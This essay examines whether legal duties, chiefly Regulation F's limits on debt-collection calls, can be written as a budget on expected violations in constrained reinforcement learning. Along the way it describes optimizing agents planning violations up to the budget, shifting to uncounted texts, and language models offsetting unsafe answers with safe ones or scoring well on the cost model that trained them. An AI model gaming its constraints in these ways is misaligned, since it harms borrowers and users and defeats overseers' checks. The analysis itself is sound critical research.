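# Can legal compliance be encoded as a budget on expected cumulative cost?

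## What a violation budget is

A violation budget is a limit on the average number of times an automated agent may break the law while pursuing some other goal. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A standard way to keep such a program safe is to assign a cost to each bad event and require the expected total cost to stay under a limit. The same method might make a program obey the law if each breach is counted as a bad event.

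Suppose a lender uses an agent to collect overdue debts. The agent decides whom to call, when and how often, and tries to recover as much money as possible. The lender tells it to keep its unlawful contacts below an average of ten a month. This instruction is precise enough for a computer to optimize under, but by giving it, the lender accepts some unlawful contacts in advance. Whether a legal duty can take this form depends on the duty.

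Software already does parts of this work. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More?*, applied reinforcement learning to the collection of very small loans, where collectors usually follow a strict sequence of harsh steps, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the missed payment. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) works toward language models that negotiate repayment on their own. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a voice agent for outbound collection calls in Thailand. Regulators are responding. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

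### The formula and its symbols

The underlying model is the Markov decision process, which describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as how much a borrower owes, when the last payment came, and how many calls the agent has made this week. The agent then takes an action, such as calling, writing or waiting. A policy specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The reward is a number the agent tries to maximize, here the dollars it collects. A cost is a second number, assigned to an act that breaks, or may break, a duty. Unless noted, the cost is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise.

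A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the second number. The agent must find the policy π that will

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The symbols have these meanings:

- t numbers the steps, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t.
- r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at that step.
- c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost at that step.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. At γ = 1 all steps count equally.
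- Σ adds up the steps of one run.
- E, the expectation, averages that sum over everything that could happen under the policy, weighting each outcome by its probability.
- d is the limit, the violation budget.

The left side of the constraint is the expected cumulative cost. Later sections discuss the cost, the expectation, the sum and the limit in turn, then the price that a limit implies.

This is still the usual statement of the problem. *SGPC* (2026) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) both use nearly the same notation for it. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. Its publisher, Routledge, lists short delays, few losses and high throughput as example goals. For quantities like these, an average is often what an engineer wants, because no individual message is required to arrive on time.

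A budget on expected cost suits physical safety less well. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that must not run too hot. The controller incurs a cost whenever the temperature enters the unsafe range, and the expected total must stay below a threshold. The survey calls the result "only statistical safety guarantees", since the process may still overheat on a given run if the average cost over many runs is low enough. It concludes that process plants need limits that hold along every path the plant may take. A borrower with a legal right is in a similar position, though the reason is what the borrower is owed rather than the risk of an explosion.

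Someone also has to choose the limit d. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) describe a variant in which the program learns a policy for every possible limit, and a person then picks the limit after seeing how much reward is lost under each one. They think this is closer to common practice, where operators may accept small violations in return for a large gain. This is sensible for many engineering limits, but applying it to a statute would mean deciding how much lawbreaking to allow after seeing the revenue it would bring in.

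### A running example

The running example is an agent that manages 10,000 overdue accounts. Each month it can make at most one prohibited call to each account, such as a call at an hour the borrower has said is inconvenient. Each prohibited call costs 1, and the budget is 10 expected prohibited calls a month. Costs are summed over one month with γ = 1, so the cumulative cost is the number of prohibited calls that month. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form, an undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps.

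The monthly count can be anywhere from 0 to 10,000. If the agent makes a prohibited call to each account with the same probability p, the expected count is 10,000 × p, and the budget requires p to be at most 0.001. The constraint also allows the probability to differ between accounts. It limits only the expected count, so an agent that meets the budget of ten can still make fourteen prohibited calls in a given month.

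If calls at bad hours bring in extra money, a policy that makes fewer of them than the budget allows earns less than it could. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore usually use up the budget. The ten calls are part of its plan, so a manager would be wrong to think of the budget as a margin for accidents.

The term "constraint violation" can mislead a lawyer. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a learning algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, "no constraint violation in every episode", where an episode is one complete run of the task. The guarantee rules out any policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget, which is always greater than zero in the paper's setting. With a budget of ten, an agent could therefore make about ten prohibited calls every month without violating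 the constraint.

### Rules, standards and per-case compliance

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is the main US federal statute on the conduct of debt collectors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation F, the set of federal rules that interprets and applies the Act.

Some of the duties in this body of law, such as the limit on telephone calls, are rules, meaning legal norms whose content is fixed before the act. Under the CFPB's (2020) final rule, a collector who calls a person more than seven times within seven days is presumed to have violated the law. A collector can work out in advance whether the next call would exceed that number, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) lists calls that do not count, such as those that fail to connect.

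A standard is a legal norm whose content someone decides by judgment after the act. For example, the ban on harassment forbids a debt collector from engaging in conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse any person. No numerical limit can fully capture that ban. The CFPB's commentary describes a collector who places seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends a string of unsolicited emails. The calls are within the numerical limit, but the conduct as a whole may still be unlawful.

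How often a collector must meet a duty is a separate question from whether the duty is a rule or a standard. Per-case compliance means meeting a duty on every occasion and toward every person to whom it applies. For example, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note in their survey of a voice agent's duties that a collector must make clear, when it first contacts a borrower, that it is trying to collect a debt. The collector owes that disclosure to each borrower. If it makes the disclosure to 9,990 borrowers out of 10,000, its compliance rate is 99.9 percent, but it has still breached its duty to each of the other ten.

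### New York's tax collection system

An early collections system built on the constrained Markov decision process went into operation in December 2009. The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, which collects over $1 billion a year in delinquent taxes, developed it with IBM. Most of the detail comes from two papers by the people who built it. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) explains the mathematics, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports on the first year.

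Before the system, every case in the department's call center followed the same path. Staff telephoned the taxpayer first. If that failed, they issued a warrant, which here means a lien against the debtor's assets, not an arrest warrant. If the warrant failed, they garnished wages or served a levy, which requires a third party such as a bank to hand over funds. State law allows a levy only after a warrant. Miller and colleagues thought the uniform path was wasteful and unfair because it treated a chronic delinquent the same as a first-time debtor with a long record of paying.

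The new system described each taxpayer by about 200 features, such as past payments, total liability and earlier warrants. It divided taxpayers into segments, estimated what each collection action would bring in from each segment, and allocated actions to collect the most over the long run. The long run matters because a warrant may bring in little by itself, and much of its value comes from the levy it makes possible later. In one segment, where every taxpayer had at least one financial source open to a levy, the system recommended warrants for 5,103 taxpayers and no action for 152. Abe and colleagues took this as a sign that the system was properly accounting for later revenue.

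Revenue rose by $83 million, or 8 percent, from 2009 to 2010, with the same resources. In a short summary with the same title as the 2010 paper, Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) add that dollars collected per warrant rose by 22 percent while the number of warrants fell by 9 percent. Dollars collected per levy rose by 11 percent while the number of levies fell by 3 percent. About 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these serious enforcement actions.

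These figures compare one year with the year before, without a control group. Collections had already been growing by 2 to 4 percent a year, so Miller and colleagues attribute only $40 million to $50 million of the first-year increase to the system. They also give reasons to have expected a poor 2010: a new program for matching bank accounts to debtors had made 2009 unusually good, and the call center was short of staff. These reasons are plausible, but they come from the system's owner and builders. The more important limitation here is that none of the published figures counts breaches of law. Warrants and levies are lawful acts, so a fall in their number shows milder enforcement but isn't evidence for or against compliance.

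Abe and colleagues' design provides the better evidence on compliance. They start with the standard formula, in which an expected, discounted, cumulative cost must stay under a bound. But they wanted to limit staff time. A telephone call took 0.14 hours, a levy 0.09 and a field visit 0.625. In their example figures, the call center had 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 calls if it did nothing else. Since the department could not use next month's hours today, the limits had to hold "at all times, rather than cumulatively". They therefore drop the sum over time and limit the average use of resources across the whole population of taxpayers at each point. Averaging across people does no harm here, because an hour not spent on one taxpayer is free for another, and no taxpayer has a right to a particular share.

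The system handled the duty to issue a warrant before a levy differently, and in two ways. First, the model had separate states for cases with and without a warrant, so the program could learn that a warrant makes a levy possible. Second, a rules engine checked each taxpayer's data against a catalog of about 300 business and legal rules and produced a yes-or-no flag for every action. Rule 2601 forbids a levy unless the taxpayer has at least one perfected warrant, that is, a lien that has taken full legal effect.

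The system then used the flags to split its segments further, into what the paper calls micro-segments, so that all the cases in a group had the same permitted actions. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best allocation under fixed limits, distributed actions among these groups. A group without warrants could therefore receive no levies, however much money they would have raised. Abe and colleagues wrote in their 2011 summary that the legal and business constraints "define the set of legal policies". The formula neither assigns a cost to unlawful levies nor allows a few of them.

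The department also treated rules other than legal ones this way. For example, another rule in the catalog stopped staff from writing to a taxpayer who had an active promise to pay, which looks more like good business than legal duty. A computer can check each of the catalog's published examples, case by case, before anyone acts, whereas a ban on harassment would have been much harder to turn into a flag.

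Later research has tended to blur the difference between the two routes. Yu and colleagues cite the New York paper for the legal and business regulations that arise in financial planning, then present keeping expected cost under a budget as the standard approach to such safety requirements. New York used roughly that sort of limit for its staff hours, but not for the warrant.

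## Turning a legal duty into a cost

Before an agent can keep its costs within a budget, someone has to write a cost function c that assigns a number to each act in each situation. In the running example, c is 1 for a prohibited call and 0 for anything else. Roy, Girgis and colleagues recommend costs of this form in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL* because people can then tell what a limit means. The expected cost of each call is the probability that it is prohibited, so the expected total is the expected number of violations. A lender could instead score every call from 0 to 100 for unpleasantness and set a budget on the total, but nobody could tell how many violations that budget allowed.

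A cost of 0 or 1 assumes that each act either breaks the duty or doesn't, and that a program can tell which at the time. Whether that is true depends mostly on whether the duty is a rule or a standard.

### Who settles the content of a duty, and when

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares legal rules and standards by when their content is determined and at what expense. Lawmakers must bear the cost of working out a rule's content in advance. A standard costs less to write, but everyone subject to it has to predict what it requires, and a court has to settle its content when a case arises. A rule therefore makes most sense where the same situation comes up often, since one effort at the start replaces many later ones. People can also find out at less cost what a rule requires before they act, so a rule is more likely to affect what they do.

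This argument favors rules most strongly for an agent that collects 10,000 debts, because the agent makes the same kinds of decision thousands of times a month and needs a number for each one before it acts. If the duty is a standard, the lender has to decide for itself what the standard requires. In effect, it writes a private rule that a court may later disagree with.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as a generalization that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs to protect its customers from annoyance. The ban covers too much, because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and too little, because it lets in other animals that would be just as annoying. If the owner made an exception whenever the ban failed to serve its purpose, the owner would be deciding every case by that purpose, and the ban would not affect the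 outcome.

Kaplow distinguishes when a lawmaker fixes the content of a law from how detailed the law is. A rule with thirty exceptions is still a rule if someone wrote all thirty before anyone acted. A lawmaker can therefore reduce the mismatch that Schauer describes by making the rule more detailed. Software can apply far more exceptions than a person could remember, so one might hope that a detailed enough cost function would match even a standard. Debt collection law is a good test of this.

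### How Regulation F limits calls

Section 1006.14 of Regulation F combines a standard with a rule. The standard is a general ban on harassment, which includes a narrower ban on calling repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse or harass. The CFPB presumes that a collector complies with the narrower ban if, for each debt, it calls no more than seven times in seven days and waits seven days after a telephone conversation about the debt before calling again, counting the day of the conversation as the first. If the collector exceeds either limit, the CFPB presumes a violation.

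Evidence can overturn either presumption. If the collector kept within the limits, the borrower can point to calls in quick succession (such as two unanswered calls within five minutes), earlier abusive language, or evidence that the collector already knew the borrower disputed the debt or wanted no more contact. If the collector went over the limits, it can answer that the law required the call, that the call concerned active litigation, that the borrower had asked for information, or that the call was urgent and gave the borrower a chance to avoid a loss outside the collector's control. The CFPB says both lists are incomplete. It lets the factors count singly or together, and to varying degrees, but gives them no weights.

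Under the bureau's stricter 2019 proposal, an eighth call in a week would have broken the law outright, apart from some excluded calls, and a collector who stayed within the limits would have been safe as far as call frequency went. The final rule, the CFPB's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020), replaced this hard limit with the two presumptions. The final text suggests this was because the narrower ban depends on intent, and a count of calls is only indirect evidence of intent. Under a hard limit, a collector would have broken the law by making an eighth call to give the borrower information that another law required, while one who made all seven calls in a single afternoon would have complied. Presumptions let a court correct both results, but they also make the duty harder to program.

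Even counting the calls takes some care. A call counts if it rings, even if nobody answers. If a borrower emails to say "You can call me", calls over the next seven days generally don't count. In one CFPB example, a collector makes eight such calls in three days. A collector may assign an unanswered call to any one of the debts it is collecting from that person. In another example, a collector with three debts owed by the same borrower places 21 unanswered calls in a week, assigns seven to each debt, and keeps the presumption of compliance. An agent that maximizes revenue would have an incentive to assign its calls this way.

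Since c can depend only on the state and the action, the state has to include a week of calls for each debt, the date of the last conversation, any consent, the messages sent by other means, and what the borrower has said. Some of this is hard to record as data. Under the final rule, for instance, a borrower doesn't have to use specific words to tell a collector that a time is inconvenient.

### Three attempts at a cost function

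The obvious cost function, which assigns 1 to each call over either limit and 0 to every other call, can penalize a call that the law requires. In one of the CFPB's mortgage examples, a collector calls a borrower once on Wednesday, April 1, and twice on each of the next three business days. On Tuesday, April 7, it places an eighth call to tell the borrower about options for avoiding foreclosure, as federal mortgage rules require. The function assigns that call a cost of 1, although the collector's legal obligation may rebut the presumption of a violation. An agent avoiding that cost would skip the required call.

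Suppose the lender exempts calls required by law and adds a daily limit, so that each call after the third in a day also costs 1. The daily limit addresses another official example, in which a collector calls once on a Wednesday and six times on that Friday. The total is seven, so the presumption of compliance applies, but the concentration of calls on one day may rebut it. Under the new function, that Friday costs 3. This is more definite than the law, which leaves open whether the collector has done anything wrong.

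The function still depends only on telephone calls. It assigns zero cost to the seven unanswered calls and the string of emails that the CFPB considers likely harassment, as long as the collector spreads the calls over the week. In another official example, a collector makes no calls but sends numerous texts a day for several days to a borrower who doesn't reply. The CFPB thinks the collector has probably broken the general ban, even though it has broken none of the specific prohibitions.

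The lender might therefore count every contact about a debt, in any medium, charge for each one above a weekly maximum, and keep the waiting period after a conversation. But the CFPB describes two calls that are identical under any count. In both, a collector talks to a borrower about a credit card debt on Friday, August 14, and calls again on Monday, August 17, which is too soon. In the first, the borrower's payment under a plan has failed, and the collector calls to warn that the creditor will add a late fee unless the borrower pays by the next day. In the second, the collector offers a discount and says it expires the next day, although the collector could have offered similar terms until the end of August. The late-fee warning may rebut the presumption of a violation, but the discount offer cannot, because the collector controlled the deadline.

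The lender could keep adding exceptions, starting with one for late-fee warnings, and each would bring the function closer to the standard. But the lender would never finish, because the official lists are open-ended and a court may give weight to a fact that nobody has raised before. The same difficulty arises outside American law. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues found that a machine could check only 8 of the 35 constraints on their Thai voice agent.

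### A probability in place of a yes or no

For a standard, the best c can return in advance is the probability that a court would find a violation on the facts. For illustration, a lawyer might put the six Friday calls at 0.4 and the seven calls with emails at 0.8. Regulation F's presumptions fit this approach fairly well because they give a low starting estimate for up to seven calls and a high one from the eighth. The listed factors then raise or lower that estimate.

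The fit is imperfect because a presumption determines who has to produce evidence and doesn't measure how likely a violation is. If a collector stayed within the limits and nobody offers evidence against it, it has complied with the narrower ban, no matter how doubtful its calls looked.

The formula can still use probabilities. If qᵢ is the probability that act i is a violation, the expected number of violations is Σ qᵢ, whether or not the acts are related. But very different policies can have the same sum. A budget of ten permits ten plainly illegal calls, or a hundred calls that each have a 10 percent chance of being illegal. A lender could defend the hundred doubtful calls in good faith, but would have no defense for the ten illegal ones.

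Uncertainty about what the law means also produces a different spread of possible costs than uncertainty about what will happen. Suppose the agent sends the same series of texts to 1,000 borrowers, and lawyers see a 1 percent chance that a court would call the series harassment. The expected cost is ten, but because the same legal answer applies to every borrower, the agent has harassed either all 1,000, with a 1 percent chance, or none. In the running example, the expected cost is also ten, but if the prohibited calls occur independently, the monthly total will usually fall between about four and sixteen.

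The lender must also base c on the probability that a court with all the facts would find a violation, which is usually much higher than the probability that a borrower sues and wins. *Evaluating Regulation F* (Ron-El and Kuehnhoff, 2022), a study for the National Consumer Law Center, found that many borrowers ignore calls from unknown numbers and can't tell which collector called about which debt. If the lender based c on expected lawsuits, the cost would be lowest for the borrowers least able to complain, and the agent would learn to treat those borrowers worst.

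Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett are more hopeful about automation in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They predict that machines will translate broad legal goals into a specific instruction for each situation, which they call a microdirective. For example, a car would display the lawful speed for the road and weather, so the driver would no longer have to judge what speed is reasonable. A microdirective would be as definite as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. A debt collection agent could learn before each call whether the call was lawful, so c would again be 0 or 1.

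For this to work, the instruction needs legal authority. If a regulator issued it, disobeying it could itself be a violation. A lender's own estimate has no such authority, however accurate the model. Someone also has to choose the machine's objective. Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, describes law made by a predictive algorithm as calibrated to produce "some balance of outcomes". In debt collection, that would mean a balance between recovering money and leaving people in peace. Congress used the general word "harass" and left much of that balance to later judgment.

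Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, object that algorithms "require all contextual decisions to be made ex ante" (beforehand). They quote Plato's *Statesman* for the view that no law can lay down what is best for everyone at all times, and they want people to keep some discretion over the result. Their concern is automated policing, where discretion can spare an offender a harsh penalty. When a company automates its own compliance, discretion in the cost function favors the company, and the borrower bears the consequences. A more accurate prediction model would not remove this conflict of interest.

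### An experiment with speed limits

A speed limit looks like one of the easiest legal duties to turn into a cost, because both the speed and the limit are numbers. Hartzog and Conti had tested this earlier with Lisa Shay and John Nelson, in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue mock speeding tickets, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts. Each programmer worked alone, and all of them used the same recording of an hour-long commute.

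Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the design in more detail. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and the researchers built a realistic set of speed limits by hand. One group had to apply the letter of the law and ticket every violation. Another had to apply the law's intent, which allowed some tolerance for minor infractions, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

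For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students in the letter-of-the-law group found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Officers usually overlook the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. This leeway is customary and separate from the tolerances written into some statutes. The car also drifted over the limit on hills, even with cruise control set to the limit.

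Much of the disagreement was about what to count as one offense. With one reading per second, ten minutes of unbroken speeding is 600 violations if a programmer counts every reading above the limit, or one if the programmer counts the whole stretch. A budget of ten violations a month therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the unit. The call limit raises the same problem. If a collector makes eight calls to a borrower on a Monday and none on any other day, it has placed one call too many. But seven seven-day periods include that Monday, so a program that counted periods over the limit would report seven violations.

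The students had no legal training, and no court ruled on which number of tickets was right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competent programmers read a simple rule differently, but it doesn't show how many of them were wrong. A newer experiment, reported in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), comes closer to measuring error and also tests whether lawyers help. Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked fifteen teams to turn a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code, with both definite and vague elements, into a tool that would show users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

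Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, including those from teams with a law student, and they typically presented the law as stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors. They too were students working on a short task, but they had nothing to gain from making the law seem stricter or more lenient. A lender's programmers work for a company that earns more when the agent makes more calls, so their mistakes might well be too lenient.

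### Conduct that the cost leaves out

A cost function can also be accurate for every act it covers and still push an agent toward acts it doesn't cover. Regulation F sets numerical limits on telephone calls but none on emails or texts. In June 2022, about six months after the rule took effect, Ron-El and Kuehnhoff surveyed 117 consumer advocates, most of them attorneys in private practice. Of the 48 who gave a substantive answer about texts, 27 said collectors were using them more than before and 3 said less. For emails, 21 of 48 said more and 4 said less. Of the 59 who answered about call limits, 39 thought collectors were generally complying.

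Some collectors worked close to the limit. An Indiana attorney told Ron-El and Kuehnhoff about clients who received six calls in seven days, none for several days, and then six more. A Florida attorney said clients hated texts more than any other kind of message because texts felt more immediate and intimate.

These findings would be expected if collectors had moved from calls to messages that nobody was counting. A simpler explanation also fits. Some collectors may have started texting because Regulation F clarified that they may use email and text messages, and they might have done so even if calls had not been limited. The survey collected impressions from people who represent borrowers and did not count messages, and the pandemic was changing collection practices at the same time.

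If c assigns a positive cost to excess calls but 0 to every text, texts use none of the budget, so an artificial agent will send as many as bring in money. The general ban on harassment still applies to those texts, but none of the agent's costs represents it.

Ron-El and Kuehnhoff recommend cutting the limit to three attempted calls a week and applying it to each consumer instead of each debt, which would stop a collector from making 21 calls a week to someone with three debts. They also want the CFPB to study Washington State's limits, which cover emails and texts as well as calls. A lender could define c to count all three. It would then have to decide how to treat messages that borrowers want, such as a reply to a question about repayment.

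## Averaging over chance and over people

The expectation in the formula averages over chance, because the same policy can lead to good and bad months. It also averages over people, because each month's total adds up calls to 10,000 borrowers.

### What a budget of ten guarantees

A doubtful reading of the law or a technical fault can make violations come all at once or not at all. Suppose the agent reads borrowers' inconvenient hours from a data file that fails to load in one month out of 100. In that month it makes 1,000 prohibited calls before anyone notices, and in the other months it makes none. The expected number per month is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the policy meets the budget. A policy that gives each account an independent 0.1 percent chance of a prohibited call also meets it. If the two policies bring in the same revenue, the formula ranks them equally.

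Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, gives the most that the budget guarantees about a single month. If X is a quantity that is never negative, then for any positive number a,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a.

This holds because every outcome in which X is at least a adds at least a times its probability to the expectation, and no other outcome subtracts from it. If the chance of 100 or more prohibited calls in a month were above 10 percent, those months alone would push the expectation above ten. A budget of ten therefore allows at most a 10 percent chance of 100 or more prohibited calls, and at most a 1 percent chance of 1,000 or more.

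The budget alone guarantees nothing stronger, because the policy with the unreliable file reaches the 1 percent figure exactly. The guarantee is weaker for counts just above the budget, since the chance of 11 or more prohibited calls can be as high as 10/11, or about 91 percent. A lender who knows that the calls are independent can predict much more, but that knowledge comes from studying the policy, and the constraint doesn't require it.

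### Two policies with the same average

In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) construct a task with one state, two steps and a budget B, in which an agent meets its budget on average but uses twice the budget a quarter of the time. The version below counts prohibited calls and sets B to ten.

On the first day of the month, an error outside the agent's control causes ten prohibited calls with probability 1/2. On the second day, the agent can make ten more, which bring in money, or none. Under a limit of ten expected calls, one of the best policies is to toss a fair coin on the second day and make the calls if it lands heads. The error and the coin each contribute five expected calls, which uses the whole budget. But they are independent, so with probability 1/4 each results in ten calls, for a total of 20.

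The agent could instead check what happened on the first day and make the extra calls only if there was no error. It would still make them half the time, so its average earnings and expected cost would be the same as with the coin, but its total would be exactly ten every month. A limit on expected cost gives the agent no reason to prefer this policy to the coin.

McMahan and Zhu also show that the overshoot can be arbitrarily large. If the error has probability δ and cost B/(2δ), its expected cost is still B/2, so the agent can still toss its coin. With a budget of ten and δ = 0.01, the error causes 500 calls, and in one month out of 200 the total reaches 510. Because the error now causes most of the harm whatever the agent chooses, this version shows how large a loss the budget allows, but the original is a better example of a bad choice.

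Lowering the budget doesn't solve the problem. To rule out a total of 20 in the original task, the lender would have to cut the budget to five. The error would use up that whole budget, so the agent could never make the profitable calls and would earn nothing. The policy that checks for an error earns money half the time and never exceeds ten. McMahan and Zhu therefore propose an anytime constraint, under which the running total must stay within the budget at every moment with probability 1. This is a strict form of almost-sure constraint, which limits the total that actually occurs, not just its average.

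### Deciding by lot

Without a cost limit, a finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, but this may not hold when expected cost is limited. Csaba Szepesvári gives a two-state example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent starts in the left state with probability β and otherwise in the right state. From the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to its reward but subtracts 1 from a second score. If it starts on the right, it stays there and gains 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second score must average at least zero.

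Let p be the probability that the agent stays when it starts on the left. The second score averages β(p − 1) + (1 − β), which is at least zero when p ≥ (2β − 1)/β. The reward falls as p rises, so when β is above one half, the best choice is p\* = (2β − 1)/β. If β = 0.8, for example, p\* = 0.75, so the agent moves right one time in four when it starts on the left and earns an expected reward of 0.4. The best policy without randomness always stays and earns 0.2, because always moving would break the limit.

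The same thing happens in debt collection. Suppose all 10,000 accounts look identical to the agent. A policy without randomness must treat them alike, so it makes the prohibited call to everyone or to no one, and only calling no one fits the budget. To use the budget, the agent has to choose at random, giving each borrower a 0.1 percent chance of a prohibited call.

A borrower who told the lender not to call before noon might ask why the agent called her at nine. The accurate answer would be that the call was worth money and a random number selected her. Szepesvári notes that making such decisions at random raises problems of accountability and explanation. With controlled pseudorandom numbers, the lender could reproduce the draw but still couldn't give the borrower a better reason. Banning randomness, however, makes the computation harder. Checking whether some deterministic policy meets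 a set of expected-cost limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

A lottery can be a fair way to share something scarce among people with equal claims to it. New York's tax department could have drawn lots for field visits because it didn't have enough staff to visit everyone. The lender doesn't need to ration respect for borrowers' hours, since it can refrain from all 10,000 prohibited calls at once. A fair draw would give borrowers equal risks, but it wouldn't justify imposing those risks.

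The need to randomize arises because the budget limits average cost. McMahan and Zhu prove that under an anytime constraint, any randomized policy can be replaced by a deterministic one that earns at least as much and whose highest possible total cost is no greater. Whenever the original policy would choose at random, the replacement takes the most valuable action the original might have taken. Every such action already had to be safe, so the replacement is safe too.

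### Safety compensation

Research on language models includes experiments on averaging over people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on human judgments of its responses. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The harm score is the cost, which is positive for an unsafe response and zero or negative for a safe one. Training maximizes expected helpfulness while keeping expected cost at or below zero. The expected cost is an average over all the prompts, so it combines responses to different users.

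Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though its second response is unsafe. Markov's inequality cannot limit the share of unsafe responses here because it requires costs that are never negative. Nine unsafe responses with a cost of 1 and one very safe response with a cost of −9 average zero, which also meets the constraint.

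A lender that scored politeness this way would let its agent offset a harassing call to one borrower by being unusually polite to another. Costs of 0 and 1 prevent this, because a lawful call earns no credit. A positive budget still has a milder version of the problem, because each borrower the agent leaves alone frees some of the budget for prohibited calls to others.

To see how compensation affects training, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of prompts on which the average cost of the language model Alpaca-7B began above, near or below the limit. They trained the model on each set with Safe RLHF and with their own method, and repeated each run five times. On the set where the average began below the limit, nearly half the responses were unsafe at the start, but the averaged constraint produced no further improvement because it was already satisfied. On the set where the average began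 near the limit, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with only a few under the new method.

They repair this by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0), so that only positive costs count, and requiring the average to be zero. In the example, −10 becomes 0 and 5 stays 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails. Nonnegative numbers can average zero only if all of them are zero, except for outcomes with zero probability. The repaired constraint is therefore equivalent to requiring every response to have a cost of zero or less.

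During training, the method sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It adjusts the model to make the safe ones more helpful. For the unsafe ones it also applies a penalty, whose weight rises as long as any violations remain. In theory the weight can grow without limit, but in practice Peng and colleagues cap it, so the penalty for an unsafe response is always finite.

They compared the finished models on test prompts, using the same cost model that had guided training. They also used GPT-4o to judge safety on a mostly separate set of prompts.

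| Starting model | Method | Safe responses, by cost model | Safe responses, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | Positive costs only | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Positive costs only | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, but more than 9 percent of its responses were unsafe by the same measure. The repaired method had an only slightly lower average cost, −13.85, but cut the unsafe share by more than half. It also scored higher on helpfulness than Safe RLHF for both starting models.

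The GPT-4o figures deserve more weight, because a model can learn to score well on the cost model used to train it. They also show an improvement, but by GPT-4o's assessment more than a quarter of the repaired models' responses still fail. A constraint that covers every case in theory still depends on how accurate the cost is and how well the training works.

### Is a limit on every case too brittle?

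In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) defend the average. Like Peng and colleagues, they penalize only excess cost, but they average first. Their penalty is proportional to max(E[C] − d, 0), while Peng and colleagues use E[max(C, 0)]. With costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, Pandit and colleagues' penalty is zero because the average is below the limit.

They argue that enforcing safety on each sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". The concern is reasonable, because if training has to reduce the single worst violation, one strange or mislabeled example can dominate training, and satisfying it may make the model's other responses worse. Instead of limiting each sample, they prove that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the expected cost within a chosen margin of the limit. This guarantee covers only the average, yet when they criticize earlier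 methods, they call per-instance guarantees essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe responses.

Newer experiments count against the claim that limits on each sample must be brittle. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained small language models with a separate limit for every training example. Their method gives each example its own penalty weight, which rises while that example exceeds its limit, whereas an averaged constraint has one weight for all examples. The method also adds a quadratic term that helps the training converge. In the safety task, the probability the model assigned to a refusal had to be at least a set threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another threshold on every safe prompt.

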